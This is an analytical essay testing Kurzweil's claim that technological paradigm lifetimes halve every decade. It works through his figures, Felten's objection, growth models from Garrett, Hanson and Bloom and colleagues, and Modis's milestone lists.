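# Are Technological Paradigms Getting Shorter-Lived?

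## The claim that paradigms last less and less time

A technological paradigm is a shared basic approach to a technical problem that engineers keep improving until a different approach replaces it. The usual example is making transistors smaller so that more of them fit on a chip. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of computing, claims that paradigms replace each other ever faster, and that around 2000 the time between paradigm shifts was halving every ten years. If he is right, people who build on a field's current leading approach, including in artificial intelligence, should expect it to lead for less time than its predecessors did.

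The word "paradigm" comes from the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn used it for an achievement that a community of scientists accepts as its model, and that settles for a while which problems are worth working on and what a good solution looks like. In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to technology. He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving a chosen set of technical problems, based on particular scientific principles and materials, and called the steady improvement within it a technological trajectory. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, defines a paradigm simply as a method or approach to solving a problem. None of these definitions specifies how long a paradigm lasts.

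### One example, four measurements

The integrated circuit, or chip, is one example of a paradigm. It puts many transistors and their wiring on one piece of material. Kurzweil dates the transistor to around 1947 and the chip to around 1958. Computer makers at first wired separate transistors together, but during the 1960s they began to switch to chips, which still lead today. The period in which one paradigm leads its field is its regime. Within a regime, performance tends to follow an S-curve. It rises slowly while engineers are learning the new approach, climbs steeply once they have learned it, and levels off as the approach nears some limit. Kurzweil expected chips to reach their limit by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide.

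The speed of paradigm change can be measured in at least four ways. A paradigm's lifetime is the number of years between taking the lead and losing it. The chip has led for roughly half a century or more and still does. The gap between successors is the time from the start of one paradigm to the start of the next, whether or not the old one has ended. It was about eleven years from the transistor to the integrated circuit. Adoption time is how long a technology takes to reach a stated share of users, such as a quarter of households owning a machine with a chip in it. The improvement rate is how fast performance rises. Gordon Moore of Intel noted in the mid-1970s that engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip every 24 months.

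Knowing one of these numbers does not give you the others. A successor can appear decades before the incumbent loses the lead, so short gaps can go with long lifetimes. A product can reach most homes in five years and stay in them for fifty. Fast improvement may even lengthen a paradigm's lifetime, since a challenger then has to catch up with a technology that is itself improving quickly. To show that paradigms are getting shorter-lived, one must therefore measure lifetimes or explain why the quantity measured tracks them.

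### What Kurzweil claims, and what he counts

Kurzweil makes the claim in a single sentence of his 2001 essay. He writes that the "paradigm shift rate", which he defines as the overall rate of technical progress, is currently doubling about every decade, meaning that "paradigm shift times are halving every decade". He adds that the acceleration is itself growing exponentially, so he gives ten years as the halving time around 2001, not as a constant. He attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which each generation of tools helps to build the next.

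He traces the trend back to the origin of life. The first steps of life took billions of years. During the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared, major shifts took tens of millions of years. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a paradigm shift took "a century or two", and by 2001 it took only a few years, as with the World Wide Web.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots milestones from the origin of life onwards. Some are replacements in the sense of the definition, as when transistors took over from vacuum tubes in computers, but most are not. For example, he treats the fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web as a paradigm-shift time, although the Web did not replace the personal computer, which people used to reach it. The fourteen years therefore don't measure how long personal computers were the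 leading technology.

The phrase also refers to different quantities in different parts of that book. Early in the first chapter, the acceleration of paradigm shift means that people change fundamental technical approaches at a rising rate, so the gaps between successive approaches shrink. Eight pages later, in the milestone chart, the quantity is the time to the next important event of any kind. Three pages after that, Kurzweil illustrates it with an adoption time, the decade or less that the Web took to get from inception to use by a quarter of the population of advanced countries. By page 25 he glosses paradigm shift simply as "technical innovation". He had also mixed these quantities in an earlier panel talk, printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), where he calls the pace of progress the paradigm shift rate and says that it doubles every decade. His evidence there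 is that electricity and the telephone took decades to reach a quarter of Americans and the Web took a few years. In Edge's *The Singularity* he again uses "the paradigm shift rate" and "the rate of progress" interchangeably.

The 2005 book rightly treats one of the four, the power of information technologies, as a separate principle. It describes that power as growing faster than the paradigm shift rate and doubling about every year.

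Kurzweil hardly measures how long paradigms last, though the claim seems to be about that. He has some reason for this, because in his account a new paradigm takes over when the old one approaches its natural limit. If that always happened promptly, a paradigm's lifetime would equal the gap between it and its successor. But the one lifetime his essay does state counts against the claim. He expects Moore's law, the fifth and latest in his series of computing paradigms, to end by 2019 after sixty years, which is far more than "a few".

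### Whether he still makes the claim

Kurzweil opens his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, by restating his law of accelerating returns in terms of cost. Information technologies get exponentially cheaper, he says, because each advance makes the next one easier to design. The restatement does not include the halving of paradigm times. He now puts the doubling time for the price-performance of computing at about sixteen months, compared with about a year in the 2005 book, and says that a dollar buys some 11,200 times as much computing as it did when that book came out. This increase is consistent with the sixteen-month figure, since it amounts to about 13.5 doublings over eighteen years.

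Kurzweil's description of the curve has also changed. In 2001 he reported plotting 49 calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would show as a straight line. The line bent upwards, because the doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years and then to one. Speaking to Science Friday about the new book, he called the line absolutely straight, with the same exponential step every year for 81 years while the hardware went from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. Taken at face value, this means that the rate of improvement stayed the same as paradigms changed. Paradigms could still be getting shorter-lived, and Kurzweil has changed his emphasis without retracting the earlier claim. But if the line is straight, the price of computing, his best-documented series, can no longer serve as evidence that progress accelerates from one paradigm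 to the next.

### Where the 20,000 years come from

Kurzweil's most striking figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. One can reproduce it by letting the rate double every decade and counting each whole decade at the rate it reaches by its end:

$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1{,}024) = 20{,}460 \text{ years}$$

The same calculation gives or closely matches several of his other numbers, so he probably used it. In a talk summarised in the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), he equated the next 90 years with 10,000 years of change and the next 100 with 20,000; the calculation gives 10,220 and 20,460. Applied backwards from 2000, it makes the twentieth century equal to 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, which is the figure in the 2005 book (the 2001 essay has 25). It also fits a century of progress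 into exactly 25 calendar years from 2000, the figure in both the essay and the book.

Counting at the closing rate is generous, because it treats each decade as if the final speed had applied from its first day. With smooth compounding the sum becomes an integral,

$$\int_0^{100} 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\,(1{,}024 - 1) \approx 14{,}800 \text{ years},$$

and counting at opening rates gives 10,230. His comparison of the two centuries, a thousand to one, survives any consistent method, since a hundred years at this pace is ten doublings and ten doublings are a factor of 1,024. The choice of method matters much less than the assumption underneath it, that the doubling goes on undisturbed for a hundred years.

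Another of Kurzweil's illustrations has misled at least one critic. In the 2005 book, the next twenty years' worth of progress takes fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, reads these as the start of a series and finds that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. That would be true if each interval were half the one before, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on adds up to 28, and progress would become infinite in 2028. A curve like that, whose doubling time shrinks so that it reaches infinity at a finite date, is hyperbolic. If the rate of progress instead doubles every ten years, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Kurzweil himself says that growth rates stay finite. The figures of fourteen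 and seven are loosely rounded, and the model doesn't depend on them.

### Running the halving forwards and backwards

The claim about shift times is easier to test than the one about progress, because it concerns a number of years. Suppose that "a few years" in 2001 meant a lifetime of five. If lifetimes halve every ten years, the lifetime in year $t$ is $5 \times 2^{-(t-2001)/10}$. The middle column of the table shows what follows. (The right-hand column allows the halving time itself to change, in a way set out below.)

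| Year | Halving time fixed at 10 years | Halving time itself shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 | about 6 × 10³⁰ years | 150 years |
| 1901 | 5,120 years | 96 years |
| 1951 | 160 years | 44 years |
| 2001 | 5 years (assumed) | 5 years (assumed) |
| 2026 | 11 months | 6 months |

A fixed ten-year halving time for paradigm lifetimes doesn't fit the past. If a paradigm lasted five years in 2001, one in 1901 would have lasted about five thousand, and the "century or two" that Kurzweil assigns to AD 1000 would have been typical around 1952. The total number of shifts is even less plausible. If they came once every five years in 2001, half as often in 1991, and so on back, all of history before 2001 would contain only about three, or five if "a few years" means three. Kurzweil counts at least four shifts in computing alone.

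His own two dated statements imply a much slower average decline. Going from 150 years in AD 1000 to 5 years in 2001 is a thirtyfold fall, or 4.9 halvings in a millennium, so the average halving time is about 200 years. Starting from 100 or 200 years instead changes that average only to about 230 or 190. A ten-year halving time in 2001 is therefore possible only if the halving time had itself fallen to about a twentieth of its average over the millennium.

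Here the claim depends heavily on the bracketed remark that the acceleration is itself growing. The right-hand column shows the simplest way to include this. Lifetimes start at 150 years in 1001 and reach 5 years in 2001, while the halving time itself falls exponentially to 10 years in 2001. The halving time then has to drop by half every 34 years, from 80 years in 1899 to 40 in 1933, 20 in 1967 and 10 in 2001. This history is coherent and far less silly. Lifetimes barely change until the nineteenth century (they are still about 140 years in 1801), and nearly all the shortening happens in the last two hundred years. But the model has three adjustable numbers and I fitted it to three points, two of them rough guesses, so the good fit is no evidence for it.

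 Any curve with three free numbers will pass through three points.

Both columns also imply that an approach that took the lead in its field in January 2026 should lose it by the end of the year. Chips clearly do not follow this pattern, but a single long-lived paradigm cannot refute a claim about the typical case.

The essay's account of recent centuries has a further problem. Kurzweil writes that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it, and that the first twenty years of the twentieth saw more than the whole of the nineteenth. Suppose that change means the number of paradigm shifts, as it must if the rate of progress is the inverse of the time per shift. At one shift every 150 years, the nine centuries up to 1800 contain six. The nineteenth century then needs more than six, so each takes under 17 years, and the years from 1901 to 1920 need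 more than six again, so each takes at most a little over three years. Shifts would already have been taking "a few years" by 1920, and eighty more years of acceleration would have made no difference. Kurzweil could reply that later shifts were bigger, so that progress can speed up while shifts come no faster. That is reasonable, but then "paradigm shift times halve every decade" no longer follows from "progress doubles every decade", and Kurzweil gives no other argument for the halving in the essay.

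### Felten's objection

In *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten disputed Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in a century. He calculated that it implies growth of about 7% a year, which is a doubling every ten years. Anything that has always doubled every ten years gains as much in its latest decade as in all the time before, so on Kurzweil's figures the world made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. Felten thought that no reasonable definition of progress could allow this, though he was not sure what Kurzweil meant by the word and took it to have something to do with human knowledge, understanding or well-being.

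Kurzweil can reply that the ten-year doubling time applies only "currently". If the doubling time was much longer in the past, the 7% rate can't be extended back to the Stone Age, and earlier ages get more credit than Felten's calculation gives them. This helps with the million years but does little for the twentieth century, because the 2005 book's figure of twenty years for that century matches a ten-year doubling time all the way back to 1900. By that reckoning, the 1990s alone still equal the previous nine decades, which brought the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power, the transistor and the structure of DNA. I suspect few historians of technology would accept that, and this is the version of the objection that Kurzweil would have to answer.

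He could also define progress as the power of information technology. The objection then loses its force, since a quantity such as the number of transistors ever made could well have grown as much in one recent doubling as in all its earlier history, and nobody finds this absurd. But a claim about the power of computers is about how fast they improve, not how long any one way of building them stays in the lead.

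Felten disputes only the speed. He called exponential progress a reasonable assumption, and his post is consistent with paradigms getting shorter-lived, with a halving time of, say, fifty or two hundred years.

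## Theoretical reasons to expect shorter or longer lifetimes

The usual argument for expecting shorter paradigm lifetimes is that technology improves at a rising rate, and that faster-improving paradigms use up their potential sooner. Kurzweil argues at length for the first claim and mostly assumes the second.

### Why progress might feed on itself

Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop, involving money, to the one involving tools. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, and he thinks this increases the growth rate itself.

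*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, describes how both loops could work. Efficient machines and institutions free time and money for research, and they make it cheaper to test and share ideas. By his estimate, a letter on horseback moved information at about 0.03 bits per second, a telegraph at 3, and the fastest fibre-optic cables of the 2000s at billions. He admits that a discovery published online is more likely to get lost among less relevant material.

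Both loops concern the improvement rate. If they work, performance per dollar should grow faster under each paradigm than under the one before it. Kurzweil once reported this pattern for computing, but he now describes the same series as a straight line.

A growing population could have a similar effect, since more people means more potential inventors. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this link in 1993. Heylighen sets out a later model by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, in which $N$ is world population and $T$ is the level of technology:

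$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a\,(bT - N)\,N, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = c\,N\,T$$

Population $N$ grows until it reaches $bT$, the number of people that the current level of technology $T$ can feed. Technology grows in proportion to both its current level and the number of people who might add to it, so its growth rate is $cN$, and doubling the population doubles that rate. Better technology then feeds more people, who improve it faster still, and the result is hyperbolic growth.

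According to Heylighen, this model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. It fails after that because families became smaller. (In a similar curve from 1960, by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, population reaches infinity in 2026.) Heylighen suggests that the feedback continues in another form, with healthier and better-educated people each inventing more. He grants that human potential is difficult to quantify, so no data comparable to the population series support this revision.

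World output has followed the same long-run pattern. According to Open Philanthropy, the economy grew faster on average as it got larger. But AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged well behind the accelerating trend. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's claim that lifetimes fell fastest in that period. The older figures are also too unreliable to support much argument. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled such data himself, thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal debate.

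### From speed to lifetime

Suppose that the rate of improvement does rise. The simplest formula for what this does to lifetimes comes from an unlikely place, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, wanted to know how long a civilisation's signals stay detectable before its technology moves beyond anything our instruments can pick up. The same reasoning applies to a paradigm. Let its performance grow at a constant rate $g$, and let $R$ be its range, meaning how many times over it can improve before it reaches its limit. It gets there after a time $L$ at which $e^{gL} = R$, so

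$$L = \frac{\ln R}{g}.$$

Garrett takes a million as a conservative range for a single technological paradigm, though he offers no evidence for the figure. A million is about 20 doublings, so the lifetime is about 20 doubling times. If performance doubles every 25 years, which is growth of roughly 3% a year, the paradigm lasts about 500 years. If it doubles every five years, or 14% a year, it lasts about 100. The table gives lifetimes in years for other combinations. (At exactly 3% the 500 years become 461.)

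| Range | 3% a year | 6% a year | 14% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 230 | 115 | 49 |
| A million | 461 | 230 | 99 |
| A trillion | 921 | 461 | 197 |

Along any row, where the range is fixed, doubling the rate of improvement halves the lifetime. The range must be squared to offset this, so a paradigm with a millionfold range that improves by 3% a year lasts as long as one with a trillionfold range that improves by 6%. That is a demanding condition, which favours shorter lifetimes. If the range grew only from a millionfold to a billionfold while the rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the lifetime would still fall by a quarter.

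A fast-moving field can keep its paradigm for as long as a slow one if it has enough room for improvement. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year, and at that rate a billionfold range takes 59 years to use up. A technology that improves by 3% a year and can get only six times better lasts about as long. The choice of range therefore matters a great deal when comparing real technologies. Garrett remarks that it makes little difference to his results, which is fair for his purpose because his growth rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

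Kurzweil's inference leaves out the range, which the formula makes explicit. If the growth rate doubles every decade and the range never changes, lifetimes that are already short do halve about every decade. Because the rate is no longer constant, as it is in Garrett's formula, growth has to be summed over time. A rate that starts at 3% and doubles every ten years uses up a millionfold range in about 50 years, compared with 461 years at a constant 3%. Kurzweil could reply that later shifts were bigger, which would mean that the range grew.

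One can test whether the range is fixed by comparing how much each paradigm in a field improved between taking the lead and losing it, but this excludes any paradigm that still leads.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) applies something close to this test to whole economies. Hanson assembled 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. Three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes, fit the series well. In his summary, each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

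| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings of world product | Doubling time × doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 | 2.0 million years |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | 6,900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 | unfinished |

World economic growth is the largest-scale example of the formula. World product grew about 480-fold during the hunting mode and about 190-fold during the farming mode. The range therefore changed little, but the growth rate rose some 250 times, so the duration of a mode fell from two million years to about seven thousand.

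The regularity rests on two completed modes and depends on how the curve is fitted. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the version in the table. That sum includes an extra mode, dominant from 1730 to 1903, during which world product grew only about ninefold. Hanson prefers the three-mode version. In that version, industry would have given way to a faster mode by 1976 or 1996 if it had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting. It did not, so either industry spans more doublings than the earlier modes or its successor is late.

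Hanson's modes are also much larger than paradigms. He describes his model as treating only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history as fundamental, and thousands of paradigms came and went within each mode. Since growth within a mode is steady, the formula would give those paradigms constant lifetimes for long stretches, with a sharp drop at each transition between modes. Kurzweil instead has lifetimes halving steadily, and dated successions of technologies could in principle distinguish the two patterns.

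### Why improvement might slow down

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the idea that the rate of progress keeps rising. They argued that progress meets a "complexity brake". The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more they have to extend their theories. They observe that closer study of the brain, their main example, keeps revealing more variation in its structure, so the task of understanding it grows as researchers learn more (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

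Allen and Greaves argued that machines would not surpass human abilities on Kurzweil's timetable. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they thought the necessary software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. AI has since advanced a long way without a detailed theory of the brain. Slow progress in brain research did not hold back the technology that seemed to depend on it, because engineers had another way to build it. Such difficulties can even shorten a paradigm's lifetime, since people have a reason to try a different approach when the current one becomes hard to improve.

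What data can test is whether each advance takes more work than the last. The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who begin with an accounting identity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the pace Moore noted, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips has therefore fallen by about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues find that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Research productivity fell similarly for most of the crops and diseases they studied, though on one measure it rose for cotton.

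To connect these figures with lifetimes, one needs to know how quickly ideas get harder to find as a technology improves. Bloom and colleagues suggest a model in which research productivity falls in proportion to $A^{-\beta}$, where $A$ is the level of the technology and $\beta$ measures how strongly returns diminish. With a research team of constant size and an initial growth rate $g_0$, the model implies that a paradigm takes

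$$L = \frac{R^{\beta} - 1}{\beta\, g_0}$$

years to cover its range. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes the earlier formula. For chips they estimate $\beta$ at 0.2, the weakest diminishing returns of any case they report. Even so, a team of constant size that began at 35% a year would need about 210 years for a millionfold improvement. At a steady 35% it takes 40.

As chips got better, chip makers spent more and hired more people, as Kurzweil's second loop predicts, but this kept the rate of improvement constant rather than raising it. If each paradigm covers a fixed range of improvement, a constant rate means that lifetimes stay the same. In the economy as a whole, productivity grew more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1930s, despite a 23-fold rise in research effort.

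Bloom and colleagues consider the possibility that each line of technology runs into diminishing returns while new lines keep arriving, as electric power followed steam. They respond that research productivity has also fallen in the aggregate, but acknowledge that the search for new products could be as productive as ever if all the extra research went into improving existing ones. They think this is unlikely, but it matters here because new paradigms come from the search for new approaches, which aggregate figures can't isolate.

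Some economists also dispute whether a falling percentage growth rate means that ideas are getting harder to find. An essay in an OECD book gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008 research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from about 100 bushels to 150. The growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% to 1%, although the same effort kept producing the same absolute gain. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet claims more generally that progress is roughly linear in every field he knows. Linear progress is the case $\beta = 1$. Whether or not it means ideas are getting harder to find, a paradigm that starts at 3% a year and can improve tenfold lasts 300 years if its progress is linear, compared with 77 if its growth is exponential.

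### New evidence on research and obsolescence

Two recent studies challenge the finding that research has become less productive. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used census records of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the return on an extra dollar of research capital had roughly doubled. Firms should invest until that return equals the cost of holding the knowledge, which depends on the after-tax price of research, the interest rate and how quickly the knowledge becomes obsolete. Since prices and interest rates had both fallen, they conclude that knowledge must be becoming obsolete faster. They also estimated the rate of obsolescence separately, from how much firms cut their own research when rivals spend more, and again found a sharp increase. A later version of the paper describes the effect as "shortening innovation lives".

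This is the most direct support in the economic literature for the idea that something in technology is getting shorter-lived. However, it concerns the commercial life of one firm's knowledge, and a paradigm can outlive many firms' versions of it. Ando and colleagues give the example of VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program for personal computers that appeared in 1979 and lost its lead to Lotus's spreadsheet in 1983. VisiCalc led for about four years, but people still use spreadsheets. The estimates also come from a model of how firms should behave, not from observed dates on which products became obsolete.

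*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) follows the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents do not explain declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Chollet dismisses patent counts as merely measuring how many people work in a field. Dividing by research input, as Fort and colleagues do, addresses that objection, but still assumes that a patent represented about the same amount of progress in 2020 as in 1980.

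If they are right, new approaches may be arriving as often as ever, which would keep the gaps between successors from lengthening. How long each approach then leads is a separate matter. (The dispute also affects forecasts about AI systems that do AI research, because, as EIG, an American policy organisation, points out, adding researchers is the obvious remedy only if low output per researcher is the real constraint.)

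*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* offers a sensible way to combine the evidence. Ideas get harder to find while people get better at finding them, and the speed of progress depends on the balance. The post predicts that the gains in finding will outweigh the growing difficulty in the long run, because acceleration is the older pattern and the recent slowdown is the exception. But the slowdown has lasted fifty years, which is a long exception to a theory that implies paradigm lifetimes should have shrunk to a small fraction of their former length in that time.

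### Incumbents that hold on

Dividing a paradigm's range of improvement by its rate of improvement gives its lifetime only if a successor takes over when the paradigm reaches its limit. Sometimes a successor takes over earlier because it improves faster or does something that users value more. Often it takes over later because users and firms are locked in to the old paradigm. They have paid for equipment and learned to use it, so a successor has to be good enough to justify starting again.

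Garrett lists the inertia of infrastructure among the things that could stretch his own estimates. Ando and colleagues note that customers loyal to a large firm may be slow to switch when a rival offers something superior. Heylighen describes paradigms that dominate people so thoroughly, economically and psychologically, that nobody explores alternatives until the old one has run out of steam. One can allow for lock-in by adding a delay $D$ to the formula:

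$$L = \frac{\ln R}{g} + D$$

If a paradigm takes 40 years to reach its performance limit and users take another 20 to leave it, doubling the rate of improvement cuts its lifetime from 60 years to 40, a fall of only a third. Faster improvement alone can't bring the lifetime below the 20 years users take to switch.

The range can change too, because competition from a new technology may prompt the owners of the old one to improve it. Historians of technology call this the sailing-ship effect, after the claim that sailing ships improved faster once steamships began to compete with them. Incumbent firms have an obvious motive to do this, and Bloom and colleagues mention a shift towards "defensive" research as one possible reason why research has become less productive. The new technology may even improve the old one directly. Hanson notes that advances in industry often passed to farming, and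 gives this as a reason why the industrial transition was much more gradual than the one from hunting to farming. In his preferred model, industry's contribution to world product overtakes the older economy's only in 2020.

Lock-in lengthens lifetimes and can do so without changing the time between successors. One could measure it as the time from when a successor first matched the incumbent on cost and performance to when most users had switched. Heylighen expects such delays to shrink as progress accelerates. But he also points out that outside the United States, mobile phones spread much faster than the Web, which appeared at about the same time, because phones were cheaper and easier to learn. Such differences between technologies of the same period could easily hide a trend, or create a false one if a list of examples happens to end with cheap, easy-to-learn technologies.

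## Milestone lists from prehistory to the present

Theory gives reasons to expect both shorter and longer lifetimes, so the claim that paradigms are getting shorter-lived has to rest on dates. The longest series of dates in its favour starts billions of years ago and appears in Kurzweil's 2005 chart "Countdown to Singularity". (The singularity is his name for a time, which he puts around 2045, when technical change will be so fast and deep that people today can hardly foresee what follows.) Most events on the chart replaced nothing, so it shows the gaps between events, not how long paradigms lasted. But if world-changing events have been arriving at ever shorter intervals since prehistory, that is some reason to expect paradigms to be replaced faster too.

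### How the chart works

To make a milestone chart, one picks and dates events, then calculates how many years ago each happened and how many years passed before the next. Kurzweil plots the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. On these scales, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10 years to 100 is as wide as the step from 1 million to 10 million. His points fall close to a straight line.

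Kurzweil cites more than two dozen papers and reference works for the chart on his book's website, under *Countdown to Singularity*. He also plots fifteen lists by different compilers together, as well as a merged series of "canonical milestones" from Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a business forecaster. Modis (2012) points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that Kurzweil used Modis's data to argue for a singularity that he, Modis, rejects, and that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent.

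The table shows six of Modis's 28 milestones.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells with nuclei | 2.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 52% |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| Earliest burials | 106,000 | 70,200 | 66% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press, New World | 539 | 316 | 59% |
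| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The second and third columns fall by factors of many millions, while the last hardly changes. The gap after each milestone is between 35% and 90% of the milestone's age, and usually about half.

### Why a straight line is not a halving every decade

A gap that stays a fixed share of the time before some end date gives a straight line of slope one on Kurzweil's axes. If $T$ is the number of years left until the end date, and $k$ is the fixed share, then

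$$\text{gap} = k\,T, \qquad \text{events per year} = \frac{1}{k\,T}.$$

As $T$ goes to zero, the number of events per year goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, and the gap between events halves whenever the time left halves. Halving the gap takes half a million years when a million years are left and 500 years when a thousand are left. It takes ten years only when 20 years are left.

Gaps that halved every decade would look different on the same chart. Going back in time, they would soon become astronomically long, so the line would be almost level near the present and then bend up nearly vertically. The chart therefore doesn't illustrate the rule that paradigm shift times halve every ten years, though it does fit Kurzweil's added remark that the acceleration is itself growing. For the halving time to be ten years in 2001, the gaps on this trend would have to shrink to zero in 2021.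 If they did so in 2045, the halving time in 2001 would have been 22 years.

Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential or double exponential and says such trends never reach a mathematical singularity. A few pages after the countdown chart, he prints a hyperbola to explain what a mathematical singularity is. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, finds it odd that Kurzweil doesn't notice that the two curves have the same shape.

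### Modis's twenty-eight milestones

Modis reached the opposite forecast from the same dates. His method first appeared in the journal article *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002). He had started with twenty milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice might be biased, so he looked for lists by other people.

Modis ended up with thirteen lists. They include the astronomer Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year, timelines from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, a table from a 1991 symposium on the history of life, and a list that the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer drew up for him. Boyer gave no dates, so Modis supplied them. Modis compiled the thirteenth list himself, partly because he needed events from the twentieth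 century and only Sagan's list, among the other twelve, reached it.

The thirteen lists contain 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time buckets that get wider the further back they go, choosing the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of a canonical milestone.

He then needed a quantity to plot. Nobody has an agreed way to measure the complexity of a universe or a society, so he defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If every milestone on the list is about equally important, with importance $I$, then the complexity added by milestone $i$ is

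$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i},$$

where $\Delta T_i$ is the gap to the next milestone. Modis's case for equal importance is that only the very greatest events make such lists, and that these should be roughly comparable.

The formula makes a milestone's complexity simply the inverse of the gap after it. The milestone of about 1950, which combines the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA, was followed by a gap of 45 years, while the first cells with nuclei were followed by a gap of 1.1 billion years. The formula therefore implies that the 1950 milestone added about 24 million times as much complexity. The data support that ratio only if the two milestones are assumed to be equally important. This doesn't matter if one reads Modis's curves only as showing how often milestones occur.

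He fitted two curves to these values, plotting them against each milestone's number in the sequence (1, 2, 3 and so on) because a curve plotted against dates would be flat for billions of years and then almost vertical. One curve was an exponential, in which each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap between milestones is about 47% as long as the previous one. The other was the bell-shaped curve that gives the rate of growth along an S-curve. It rises like an exponential at first, peaks at the midpoint of the S-curve and then falls symmetrically.

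The curve is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time, because gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total. Modis's fit put the next four gaps at 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. It implied that all future milestones would occur in less than 26 years, with successive ones five days apart towards the end.

He preferred the bell-shaped curve, partly because of that absurd ending and partly because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. These percentages come from a chi-square test and give the chance that, if the curve were true, random error alone would produce a misfit at least as large as the one observed. A value of 30% is therefore no reason to reject the exponential.

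The bell-shaped curve's better fit also depends heavily on the gap between the milestone of 1950 and its successor. With Modis's published parameters, the exponential gives a gap of 29 years and the bell-shaped curve gives 42, while his list has 45. The evidence for that gap is mainly his own list, and he assigned the error margins for the last hundred years himself because there was no cluster of dates to calculate them from. In 2012 he called the quality of the fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments".

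The fitted curve peaks around 1990, just before the 28th milestone, the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dates to 1995. On this fit, change was fastest at the peak and milestones become rarer afterward. Because the curve is symmetric, he also concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life. He checked the method on thirteen "critical transitions" that Richard Coren had listed in a book on evolution, and got a peak around 1860. Modis considered this exceptionally good agreement for so coarse a list, though he granted that it was partly luck. The 130-year difference is small on a scale of 15 billion years, but it is large for anyone who wants to know whether change is speeding up or slowing down now.

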